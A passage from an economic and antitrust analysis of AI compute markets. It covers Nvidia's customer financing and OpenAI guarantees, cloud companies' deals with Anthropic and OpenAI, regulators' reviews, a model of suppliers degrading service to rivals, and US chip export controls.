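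In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's designs and hired Ross and other senior managers. FitzGerald presents the deal as the loss of one of the few remaining alternatives to Nvidia. Nvidia describes the license as non-exclusive, so Groq can offer its designs to others. This limits the harm, but a chip designer that has lost its leaders is a weaker competitor even if it keeps its patents.

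### Bundling networking and software

A large AI model runs on thousands of chips at once, so the equipment that connects them matters almost as much as the chips. Nvidia also sells this networking equipment, mostly through the business it gained when it acquired the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020. According to 2024 press reports, American officials were asking whether Nvidia charged customers more for networking equipment if they also bought rival chips.

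Suppose Nvidia sells a GPU for $30,000, its networking for $10,000, and the two together for $34,000. A customer who buys a competitor's GPU must pay the full $10,000 for Nvidia's networking. The competitor therefore has to charge less than $24,000 for an equally good GPU, though Nvidia lists its own at $30,000. If it can't, it may lose the sale even if its chip is cheaper to make.

Nvidia has an engineering reason to sell complete racks. A standard Vera Rubin rack joins 72 GPUs so closely that they can work almost as one machine, and Nvidia designs the chips and connections for each other. That wouldn't explain charging AMD customers more for networking equipment sold separately, and no public document establishes that Nvidia has done so.

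Nvidia's CUDA software already ties customers to the company without any contract. In November 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to acquire Hugging Face, which may extend this advantage. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, and many developers use its tools to run them. Nvidia had told investors in August that open models promote the use of its products, but could reduce demand for those products if people mostly ran the models on competitors' platforms. Nvidia therefore has a motive to make Hugging Face's tools work best on its own chips, but also to keep the site open to everyone, because a popular site attracts more developers.

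### Reserving supply ahead of rivals

Nvidia's commitments to buy supply and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. The July total was mainly for memory and manufacturing, and nearly all of it was due by January 2029. A competitor that needs HBM or advanced packaging has to buy from the supply that Nvidia and the other large buyers have not taken.

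The size of these commitments would be suspicious only if Nvidia couldn't use the supply. Its cost of goods sold was about $29 billion in the October quarter. At that rate, $390 billion would last more than three years, but if those costs keep nearly doubling every year, Nvidia would use up the same amount in about 21 months. These figures are consistent with Nvidia's explanation that it is securing what it needs to meet demand for several years.

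The published total of $390 billion may overstate what Nvidia has reserved, because it can cancel or reschedule some agreements before it places firm orders. The total may also omit unwritten agreements. Elon Musk wrote in November 2026 that many of Huang's supply deals "were a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract" (Tangermann, 2026, *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*). Musk's AI company buys from Nvidia, but he gave no details. If he is right, some of Nvidia's priority with suppliers doesn't appear in any filing, and a competition authority would have to ask the suppliers about it.

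### How Nvidia finances its customers

Nvidia held $99 billion of shares and similar stakes in other companies at the end of July 2026 and had promised to invest another $25 billion. Its stakes in private companies alone rose from $3.8 billion to $47.9 billion in a year. Ramzanali's list of customers in which Nvidia has invested includes almost every specialist AI cloud company and every major independent developer of AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral.

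Nvidia also began making a new kind of agreement with cloud companies in the spring of 2026. The cloud company buys Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia promises to rent capacity from it, typically for six years. If the cloud company finds customers who will pay more, it can rent the capacity to them, and Nvidia's obligation shrinks. Nvidia may also receive a share of that revenue. These promises totaled $36 billion in July.

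For a small cloud company, this arrangement works like insurance against empty data centers, which makes it easier to borrow. Nvidia argues that such companies have plenty of customers but can't borrow as cheaply as the hyperscalers. The arrangement helps them compete with Amazon and Microsoft, but because they get the insurance by buying Nvidia's hardware, it also makes it harder for other chipmakers to compete with Nvidia. AMD would have to offer something similar to win the same order.

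### Following the money to OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI built at least 10 gigawatts of data centers with Nvidia's systems. Nvidia would invest the money as each gigawatt came into use.

Huang had estimated a month earlier that Nvidia's products accounted for about $35 billion of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. An investment of $10 billion per gigawatt would therefore have returned to Nvidia as payment for its products, along with another $25 billion from OpenAI or its lenders. Nvidia would have spent perhaps $9 billion making the products, leaving it with about $16 billion in cash and $10 billion in OpenAI shares. OpenAI would in effect have received a discount of almost 30% in exchange for shares.

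The companies did not carry out that plan. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in an OpenAI funding round. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) records $18.6 billion spent on all private investments in the quarter ending April 26, up from $0.6 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so Nvidia can't have paid the whole $30 billion by then.

In August 2026, Nvidia guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent and power payments, up to a total of $105 billion, for a data-center campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, an energy and data-center developer, is building the campus, and an OpenAI affiliate will lease 4.25 gigawatts of capacity there for 20 years. In exchange for the guarantee, the campus will host only Nvidia's hardware, with limited exceptions.

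| Date | What Nvidia offers | What Nvidia receives | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Up to $100 billion, in stages | OpenAI shares and a customer for 10 gigawatts of systems | Not carried out |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | OpenAI shares | Agreed, with payment in more than one quarter |
| August 2026 | Guarantees of up to $105 billion | A campus reserved for its hardware | First phase due in the year beginning February 2028 |

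Nvidia pays nothing under the guarantees unless OpenAI defaults. OpenAI pays rent to SB Energy, which can borrow more easily because Nvidia guarantees its tenant's obligations. The buildings are filled with chips bought from Nvidia. Each guarantee starts only when one of the nine phases opens, shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent, and ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

By November, Nvidia's maximum possible loss under all its guarantees had reached $118 billion, according to 界面's *英伟达披露最高1180亿美元担保敞口，其中1050亿美元涉及OpenAI数据中心项目* (2026). Most of that amount depends on buildings that don't yet exist.

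### Rival chipmakers

The Ohio agreement comes closest to foreclosing rival chipmakers. Chipmakers need sites with enough power to run their chips, and these take years to prepare. Nvidia has told investors that it concentrates on "exceptional sites" and described land, power and buildings as critical to its sales. At each such site that Nvidia reserves, AMD and OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, can compete only for the exceptions.

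At Huang's 2025 figure, 4.25 gigawatts would bring Nvidia almost $150 billion in sales, and more when OpenAI replaced the chips. With a gross margin near 75%, Nvidia could make a large profit even if it lost a substantial part of the guarantee. So if OpenAI couldn't have leased the campus without help, the agreement could be profitable for Nvidia without weakening its rivals. If OpenAI would have built there and bought Nvidia's chips anyway, Nvidia gained little for its risk except the exclusion of other chipmakers. OpenAI's talks with other lenders and landlords would show whether it needed Nvidia's help.

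Rivals have responded with their own offers. In October 2025, AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of GPUs and gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if it met certain targets. This fits Boudreaux's argument that competitors can bid for the same contract. But customers now compare financing as well as chips, and few chip designers could guarantee $105 billion. A new company could offer hardly any financing, even if it had a better chip.

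Ramzanali argues that investments like these can inflate sales, raise prices and reduce supply for other customers, and strengthen dominant firms. He suggests that Congress consider banning suppliers from investing in their customers, capping their stakes, or separating chip and computing suppliers from AI businesses. A complete ban would remove the advantage Nvidia gets from its wealth, but it would also hurt the small cloud companies and AI developers that banks consider too risky, leaving more of the market to hyperscalers. His more modest suggestion of a congressional investigation would be a better start, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of these investments came with conditions about buying chips.

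### Rival labs and the value of many customers

A cloud company with a leading AI model may gain when a competing developer runs short of compute. Nvidia develops its own open models, called Nemotron, but none competes to be the best, so Nvidia gains little when a developer fails. It is at greater risk from having too few customers. If one buyer took half of its chips, that buyer could demand lower prices or delay purchases until it had designed a replacement. Nvidia's largest customers are already designing replacements.

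When Nvidia reported its July quarter, Huang said that one lab had been driving the construction of data centers a year earlier, and that many labs, startups and developers of open models were now driving it. He welcomed the change.

In Rey and Tirole's model, a bottleneck owner that can't promise to limit its sales earns less when it has more competing customers, which would give Nvidia a reason to favor exclusive deals. During a shortage, however, the memory supply limits how many chips Nvidia can make, so it can benefit from having many customers without flooding its own market. If memory became plentiful, exclusive deals would be more attractive to it.

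Nvidia's shares in AI labs can give it a reason to favor those labs when it allocates chips. Suppose Nvidia owns 4% of lab A and none of lab B, and sends A $10 billion of chips that B had ordered. Nvidia's sales stay the same. If the extra chips make A worth $5 billion more, Nvidia's shares gain $200 million. But if B then moves $300 million of later orders to Google's TPUs, Nvidia loses about $225 million in gross profit, leaving it about $25 million worse off. If Nvidia also owns 4% of B, and B's value falls by $5 billion, the loss on its B shares cancels the gain on its A shares.

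Nvidia's entire $99 billion share portfolio was worth little more than its gross profit in the October quarter, about $87 billion, so it would be foolish to endanger the chip business for the sake of the shares. But gains on the shares still made up about 17% of its profit before tax in the first half of the fiscal year.

Jing goes further and argues that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require favoritism. This claim is too strong, because directors have wide discretion over how to earn a profit, and favoritism could easily lose money. Her concern is more convincing for universities, nonprofits and small open-source developers. They order little and have few alternatives, so Nvidia could serve them last without losing much business. But it might do the same even if it had not invested in any customers, because large orders are worth more.

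American law offers such customers little help. Jing explains that in *Aspen Skiing* (1985) the Supreme Court held a monopolist liable for ending a profitable arrangement with a competitor to exclude it, and that *Trinko* (2004) narrowed this rule. A plaintiff now has to show that the monopolist gave up profitable sales for no reason except to harm a competitor. When Nvidia has more orders than chips, it can refuse a customer without giving up any profit. The refused customer also usually competes with a company Nvidia has invested in rather than with Nvidia itself, so those precedents apply even less closely.

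Nvidia's financing probably forecloses rival chipmakers from some sites and customers, though not from the whole market. There is no good evidence that it has foreclosed rival labs, and Nvidia's interest in selling chips to every lab is a strong reason to doubt that it has.

### Where the investigations stand

In November 2026, several news organizations reported the newest American investigation, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets, was examining Nvidia's accounts. The SEC would not confirm this. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* describes an inquiry at an early stage that could end without charges.

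Nvidia's guarantees of loans to startups that buy its chips may bear on foreclosure. Estrada (2026), in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette*, relates reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, raised concerns in the spring about how the company chose the borrowers and valued the guarantees. If Nvidia valued them too low, its financing of customers cost more than its accounts suggest, and it may have sacrificed more profit to keep those customers than outsiders can see. Nobody has established that Nvidia undervalued the guarantees. On November 17, Kress told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support.

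The competition inquiries are older and have moved slowly. In 2024, the press reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia penalized customers who bought rival chips. Nvidia denied receiving a subpoena.

French officials searched Nvidia's local offices in September 2023. In a June 2024 opinion, the French competition authority expressed concern about developers' dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. In December 2024, the European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among GPUs. Reuters reported that month that the Commission was also asking whether Nvidia tied its GPUs to other products.

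China went further than other jurisdictions. Its market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020 on conditions that included limits on bundling. In September 2025, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law and said it would investigate further. Nvidia replied that it complied with the law. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, so politics may have influenced its timing.

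The competition authorities had probably not brought a formal charge that threatened Nvidia with a large fine by August 2026. The litigation note in the company's filing that month describes only shareholder lawsuits in detail. It mentions government investigations in one general sentence, in which Nvidia predicts that they won't do it material harm. A charge of that kind would normally appear in such a note.

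## Cloud companies' agreements with AI developers

Unlike Nvidia, which has no leading AI model to protect, Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models and rent computing capacity to their competitors OpenAI and Anthropic. That gives them a motive for foreclosure, but they have also bought shares in these competitors and earn a great deal by supplying them.

In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. A year later, it published a staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

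### What FTC staff found in the contracts

Each cloud company received shares in the developer and some right to its revenue. The developer also had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, an arrangement staff called "circular spending". Part of the money comes back to the investor as payment, as in Nvidia's original plan to invest in OpenAI, so a cloud company would lose less than the announced sum if the developer failed.

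The developers got discounted computing, and the cloud companies got, to varying degrees, technology from the developers' models and information about the models' performance, the developers' finances, and their future hardware needs. Some agreements let the companies place engineers in each other's offices or design chips together. A cloud company that builds its own models could use this information to compete with its partner. Knowing how badly the partner needs more capacity could also help it negotiate the price.

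Staff identified two other risks. A cloud company might limit the computing it offers to developers other than its partner, and the contracts might make it expensive for the partner to leave. Staff did not carry out a full antitrust analysis or conclude that anyone had broken the law. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported only part of the report, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak took the same position. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later.

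### How the agreements have changed

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI was the most restrictive and has loosened the most. For years Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. In January 2025 the companies replaced this exclusivity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere only if Microsoft chose not to provide it. In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, Microsoft gave up that right. The restructuring left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI and the right to use its models and products until 2032. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

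OpenAI and Microsoft then made agreements with each other's competitors. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025, and Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Besanson (2026) notes in *The Inference Bottleneck* that by March 2026 Microsoft was also offering Anthropic's Claude models in Copilot, its AI assistant.

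Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google have grown, and its filings for its stock-market listing set out the terms. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), and will invest up to $15 billion more as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and may provide another $20 billion. Google can delay some of that money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

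| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment announced by January 2025 | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Position since then | About 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring | $18 billion invested by June 2026, up to $15 billion more available | About $10 billion invested in 2026, up to $20 billion more available |
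| Developer's spending commitment | $250 billion of additional Azure services | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Exclusivity or first refusal | Exclusive until January 2025, first refusal until October 2025 | Primary cloud provider, not exclusive | Not exclusive |
| Limit on ownership | | 12% | 14.99% |

Amazon and Google can each waive the limit on their own stake in Anthropic, but their shares carry almost no votes, so neither company can use its shares to make Anthropic buy from it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting stock as mainly "strategic business partners".

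The spending commitments are a stronger tie. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports a third minimum, $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and calculates that the three average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave early only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, although it can also cancel any Microsoft capacity that is never delivered.

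These terms serve the ordinary purpose of assuring sales before cloud companies build, which memory makers also want. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, so without minimums the cloud companies would carry much of that risk.

But the minimum commitments also weaken a supplier's reason to treat its customer well. If Anthropic could leave at any time, Google would lose revenue as soon as its service got worse. Under a minimum commitment, Google would receive the same payment unless the service became bad enough to breach the contract. Outsiders can't tell how far the service could decline before that happened. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the published contracts black out the price of each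 group of chips, the revenue targets behind Google's financing and the capacity targets behind Amazon's.

### The UK merger decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined all three partnerships as possible mergers but did not open a full investigation into any of them. British merger law covers outright purchases and also applies when one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, for instance through a minority stake and a board seat.

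In September 2024, the CMA decided that it had no power to review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK revenue was not above £70 million and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any relevant market. In November 2024, it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025, it found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but that this had not since grown into control, so there was no new merger to review.

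In a fourth case, in 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI developer, and licensed its technology. Jackson and Hogg report that the CMA treated this as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company. The CMA cleared it because it considered a substantial loss of competition unlikely. Germany's competition authority found that the deal did not meet its national thresholds.

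The decisions on the three partnerships depended on control and size, so they are weak evidence about foreclosure. A supplier can send a customer fewer chips without any influence over that customer's board. The facts have also changed. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and would almost certainly pass a revenue test in Britain today, and Google has invested several times as much as it had when the CMA cleared its partnership.

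### Why Google sells to a competitor

Google is the clearest case of a company that could foreclose a rival developer by keeping every TPU for itself. It owns more AI compute than anyone else and develops Gemini, which competes with Claude.

Google is selling Anthropic more TPUs. On top of the $121.3 billion minimum, Anthropic has agreed to buy TPU capacity from Google and other suppliers for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic also leases equipment from Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs.

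Google would lose these sales if it refused to supply AI developers. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on Google's TPUs, and Google keeps $3 billion of that after its costs. If Google cuts the developer off, the developer finds other chips for most of its work but still loses $4 billion of its own sales. If a quarter of those lost sales go to Gemini and Google keeps 60 cents of each dollar, Google gains $600 million from Gemini but loses the $3 billion it earned from the developer's TPU spending.

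The answer reverses if the developer has no other supplier. If it loses $20 billion of sales and half of those customers move to Gemini, Google gains $6 billion, twice what it gave up.

A shortage can also make it profitable for Google to refuse the developer, for the same reason that Nvidia can turn customers away at no cost. If another customer that doesn't compete with Google is waiting to rent the same TPUs at the same price, Google loses none of its $3 billion by refusing, so even the $600 million gain is enough. Google might also want the chips for Gemini.

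Google's shares in Anthropic pull the other way. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a funding round in the first half of 2026. If Google owned 14% of the company at that price, and a refusal to supply it knocked a tenth off its value, Google would lose about $13.5 billion on paper. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake at roughly $74 billion in the spring, when it was using a valuation of only $380 billion. (A stake this large has a cost for customers too. If Google gains when Anthropic does well, it has less reason to compete hard against Claude on price.)

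The cloud companies also profit from selling Claude. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic offers Claude on all three clouds and pays each company a fee for the customers it reaches there. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A cloud company could hurt Anthropic by steering business customers toward its own models, but it would lose its fees and perhaps the customers, who could buy Claude through another cloud company.

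Google has good reasons to keep supplying Anthropic for now. One is the contract, since cutting off capacity Google has already promised would be a breach, which could free Anthropic from paying the minimum. Google has more discretion over capacity it hasn't yet promised, so Anthropic will depend most on Google's goodwill when it needs more chips during a shortage or when the contract ends in 2033.

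### Besanson's model of a supplier that degrades its service

Google could also keep supplying a rival but give it worse service. Besanson, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella, modeled when this would be profitable for a supplier that sells access to an AI model and also has its own application built on that model. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to companies whose coding tools compete with Claude Code. The same reasoning applies to a cloud company that rents chips to a competing developer.

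The symbols are:

- q_U is the quality of service that the supplier gives its own application, and q is the quality it gives each rival. Both run from 0 to 1 and cover speed, reliability, usage limits and access to features.
- α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the service. The rest comes from the application maker's own work. (It has no connection with the input price in Salop and Scheffman's formula.)
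- m is the supplier's profit on each sale of its own application.
- s_U is the market share of the supplier's application, and s is the share of each rival's.
- p is the fee that each rival pays for access.
- ρ is the probability that a rival buys access at all, and η is the percentage by which that probability rises when q rises by 1%.
- γ sets how fast the cost of providing quality rises. Quality q costs γq²/2.

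The supplier raises the quality of its own service until a little more would cost as much as it earns in extra customers:

γq_U = αm s_U(1 − s_U)

Better service for a rival brings in more access fees, because more rivals sign up. But it also draws customers away from the supplier's own application. The supplier stops where

γq = pρη/q − αm s_U s

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the gap between the two:

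q_U − q = {αm s_U[(1 − s_U) + s] − pρη/q} / γ

The supplier therefore gives its rivals a worse service than itself if

αm s_U[(1 − s_U) + s] > pρη/q

Degrading the service is profitable when the customers the supplier gains for its own application are worth more than the access fees it loses as rivals leave. A higher margin m increases the gain, while a higher access fee p or rivals that leave more readily increase the loss.

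These formulas follow from the two conditions in the paper's appendix. The last one is awkward to use, though, because q appears on the right and depends on everything else. Solving the second equation for q and substituting removes it:

(αm s_U)²(1 − s_U)(1 − s_U + s) > γpρη

Suppose a supplier's application has half the market, four rivals have 10% each, and 10% of customers buy nothing. With α = 0.8, m = 2 and Besanson's baseline values for the other parameters (γ = 1, p = 0.15, ρ = 0.5 and η = 0.5), the left side is 0.192 and the right side is 0.0375, so the supplier degrades its service. It gives itself a quality of 0.4 and its rivals about 0.16, a gap of 0.24.

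The gap disappears if the access fee rises to about 0.77, five times the baseline, or if η rises to about 2.6, which means that a 1% fall in quality would drive away 2.6% of the rivals.

### Where the model falls short

Besanson applied the model to four companies and reported the largest gap for Google, 0.27, but that number does not follow from the formula. With the paper's values for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and γ = 1), the quality that Google gives itself is 0.32 × s_U(1 − s_U), which is at most 0.08. Since its rivals' quality can't fall below zero, the gap can't exceed 0.08 either. With the 20 rivals that the paper assumes and half the market for Google, the formula gives rivals a quality of about 0.19, which is better than Google's own. The reported gap for OpenAI, 0.20, is also too large, because the formula allows at most 0.09.

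The margins are probably the source of the problem. In the model, a company with market share s_U earns a margin of 1/(1 − s_U), which is always more than 1 and gives the margin of 2 in the worked example. The 0.4 margin for Google comes from its parent company's accounts and analysts' estimates, and is on a different scale. Besanson also ranks companies by how many products using AI they own, but the formula for the gap doesn't include this measure.

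Besanson describes the numbers as illustrative, not as estimates, and that caution is justified. The ranking that puts Google first rests on judgment. The mechanism still holds, but it remains unclear whether any real company meets the condition.

Some of the model's simplifications make degradation look more attractive than it is. Rivals in the model pay a flat fee for access, whereas real developers mostly pay for what they use. If a supplier's bad service drove away half of a rival's customers, the supplier would immediately lose about half of that rival's payments, even if the rival stayed. The model also has only one supplier, though Besanson acknowledges that the real market has three big ones and includes the threat of rivals switching in η. Where switching is easy, η is large and degradation isn't profitable.

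Contracts can change that. In a second version of the model, rivals build their products around the supplier during a first period, when the service is good. Switching is expensive in the second period, so the supplier lets the service decline until rivals are barely willing to stay. This fits the worry about minimum commitments, although a developer as large as Anthropic can anticipate the second period and bargain over it.

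Nobody has shown that this has happened. In the spring of 2026, developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic was moving its compute to newer models. Anthropic denied deliberately doing so. Besanson treats the episode as something to test, since a capacity shortage or a change in what people were using the model for could look the same from outside. The proposed test sends identical requests through a company's own product and its service for outside developers, at the same time of day, for several months. A persistent difference would be hard to explain by a temporary shortage.

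### Models offered only to selected partners

A supplier can also keep its best model from most customers. Besanson extended the economic model to cover this after Anthropic gave only a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. The extension uses two measures. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in capability between the best model and the one everyone can buy, as a share of the best model's capability. If the best model scores 100 on a test and the public one scores 70, τ is 0.3. Partner exclusivity, κ, is the fraction of paying customers who can't use the better model.

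Besanson argues that the supplier's gain from foreclosure rises with τ as long as some customers are excluded, and rises with κ as long as the restricted model is better. Competitors can match a faster service fairly soon, but a restricted model remains an advantage until the supplier stops withholding it or someone else builds one as good.

The proof is less complete than the one for degraded service because it counts the customers that excluded companies lose to the supplier but omits the fees those companies would have paid for the better model. If those fees would have been large, excluding the companies loses money, and the gain need not rise with κ.

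A supplier may also have a good reason to restrict a model. One that can find security flaws could do great damage if misused, so limiting access can benefit the public even when it also benefits the supplier. To distinguish justified restrictions from foreclosure, Besanson would require a company to publish its reason for the restriction, admit every organization with a comparable need, including competitors, and state the conditions for a wider release. The requirement to admit competitors is the most useful, because a company trying to foreclose rivals would find it the hardest to meet.

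### Developers with several suppliers

The law professor Jonathan Barnett has argued that developers use several suppliers, which makes it hard for any one supplier to foreclose. Anthropic fits this description. It trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs and, according to its listing documents, AMD's as well. It rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and from smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda. If Google offered poor terms, Anthropic could place its next order elsewhere.

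The SpaceXAI agreement is the most striking example because Elon Musk's company develops Grok, which competes directly with Anthropic's models. Anthropic first rented more than 300 megawatts at the Colossus 1 data center, and Verdict later reported that the agreement had been extended to a second site, Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's listing documents, quoted in Willison (2026), the price in May 2026 was $1.25 billion a month. By October, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity, and up to $120.5 billion in total. SpaceX also plans to rent capacity to other companies. A company whose main aim was to weaken a competing lab would not have rented Anthropic this capacity.

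But the exit terms limit what this example shows. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. The capacity that SpaceXAI could withdraw costs $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, which is more than the average yearly minimum that Anthropic has promised to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. SpaceXAI would lose a great deal of money by cancelling, but it might still do so if Grok needed the chips or if another customer offered the same price.

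Having several suppliers also protects Anthropic less in a shortage. Its minimum commitment to Google averages $16.5 billion a year, and it must pay all its suppliers $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. If Anthropic lost roughly a quarter of its compute, it could not quickly replace it when other suppliers' capacity was already sold. Software tuned for a TPU also needs work before it runs well on Trainium. Barnett's argument is strongest over several years, as Anthropic places new orders and suppliers build new data centers.

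Small developers have less bargaining power than Anthropic, which can make suppliers compete for its business because it has promised to spend $895.4 billion on compute and infrastructure. A university group or a new company can't make commitments that large, and may find little capacity left to rent once cloud companies have reserved it for large customers. The FTC has raised a similar concern about developers without a partner. As with Nvidia's small customers, this can happen without any plan to foreclose them, because large orders are worth more to suppliers.

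On the public evidence, the cloud companies have not foreclosed the leading developers. Microsoft has given up its exclusive rights, Google and Amazon have increased their sales to Anthropic, a competitor, and Jackson and Hogg found no completed enforcement action over AI infrastructure anywhere by late 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether the terms are fair. Settling that would require Google's and Amazon's internal records of how they allocate chips, in particular how long Anthropic waits for new chips and what price it pays, compared with the teams that build Gemini and Amazon's models.

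## US export controls on AI chips and memory

The US government has published its reason for keeping AI hardware from China, whereas outsiders can only guess why Google or Nvidia allocates chips as it does. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) exports in order to "slow PRC [People's Republic of China] attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production" (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). The open question is how well this deliberate foreclosure works.

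Unlike a firm, a government doesn't have to earn back what it spends on foreclosing rivals. Much of the cost of these controls falls on the American chipmakers that lose Chinese customers. Some American companies may also gain. For example, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon no longer have to bid against Chinese buyers for most of the world's HBM.

### How the rules changed

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
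| October 2022 | BIS required licenses to send advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China |
| October 2023 | BIS revised the performance limits and extended the license requirement to more countries |
| December 2024 | BIS added HBM |
| January 2025 | BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and a rule on checks by chip manufacturers |
| April 2025 | The government required a license for Nvidia's H20, halting sales |
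| May 2025 | BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The government allowed H20 sales again, and China then restricted imports |
| January 2026 | BIS began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS required licenses for large-scale rental of chips to Chinese companies |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the 2022 rule partly because companies could get around it by shipping through third countries. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 limits with a slower chip, the H800, and responded to the 2023 limits with the H20.

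The HBM rule covered memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which included every HBM stack then in production. It also applied to memory made in South Korea, because the United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology or tools. HBM already attached to a processor fell under the chip limits instead, so a Chinese company could still get HBM by buying a permitted Nvidia chip.

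The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, but sellers of HBM had until December 31 to comply, and Samsung kept shipping large quantities to Chinese customers that month. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the controls took hold, enough for 1 to 2 million AI chips, and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The grace period therefore postponed much of the rule's effect by well over a year.

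*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2025) required contract manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had been using processors made by TSMC.

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and let them resume three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also loosened its policy on the H200, a much faster chip. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licenses for the H200, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it agreed to judge each application on its merits.

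The conditions for an H200 export license give American buyers priority. The seller must certify that the exports won't delay any American order or take manufacturing capacity from chips for American customers. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. If a commercial supplier served its favored customers first and capped sales to everyone else, it would look like input foreclosure.

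The November 2026 rule closed the largest remaining gap in the controls. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. BIS now requires a license for chips going to a data center that provides computing above a set threshold to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several linked sites. Those that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027,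 to get a license.

Nvidia then stopped selling AI chips to China even though the US government had approved sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Harvey Jones, the chair of Nvidia's board, pointed to "national security dynamics" that were changing the company's market.

### How the controls raise a Chinese developer's costs

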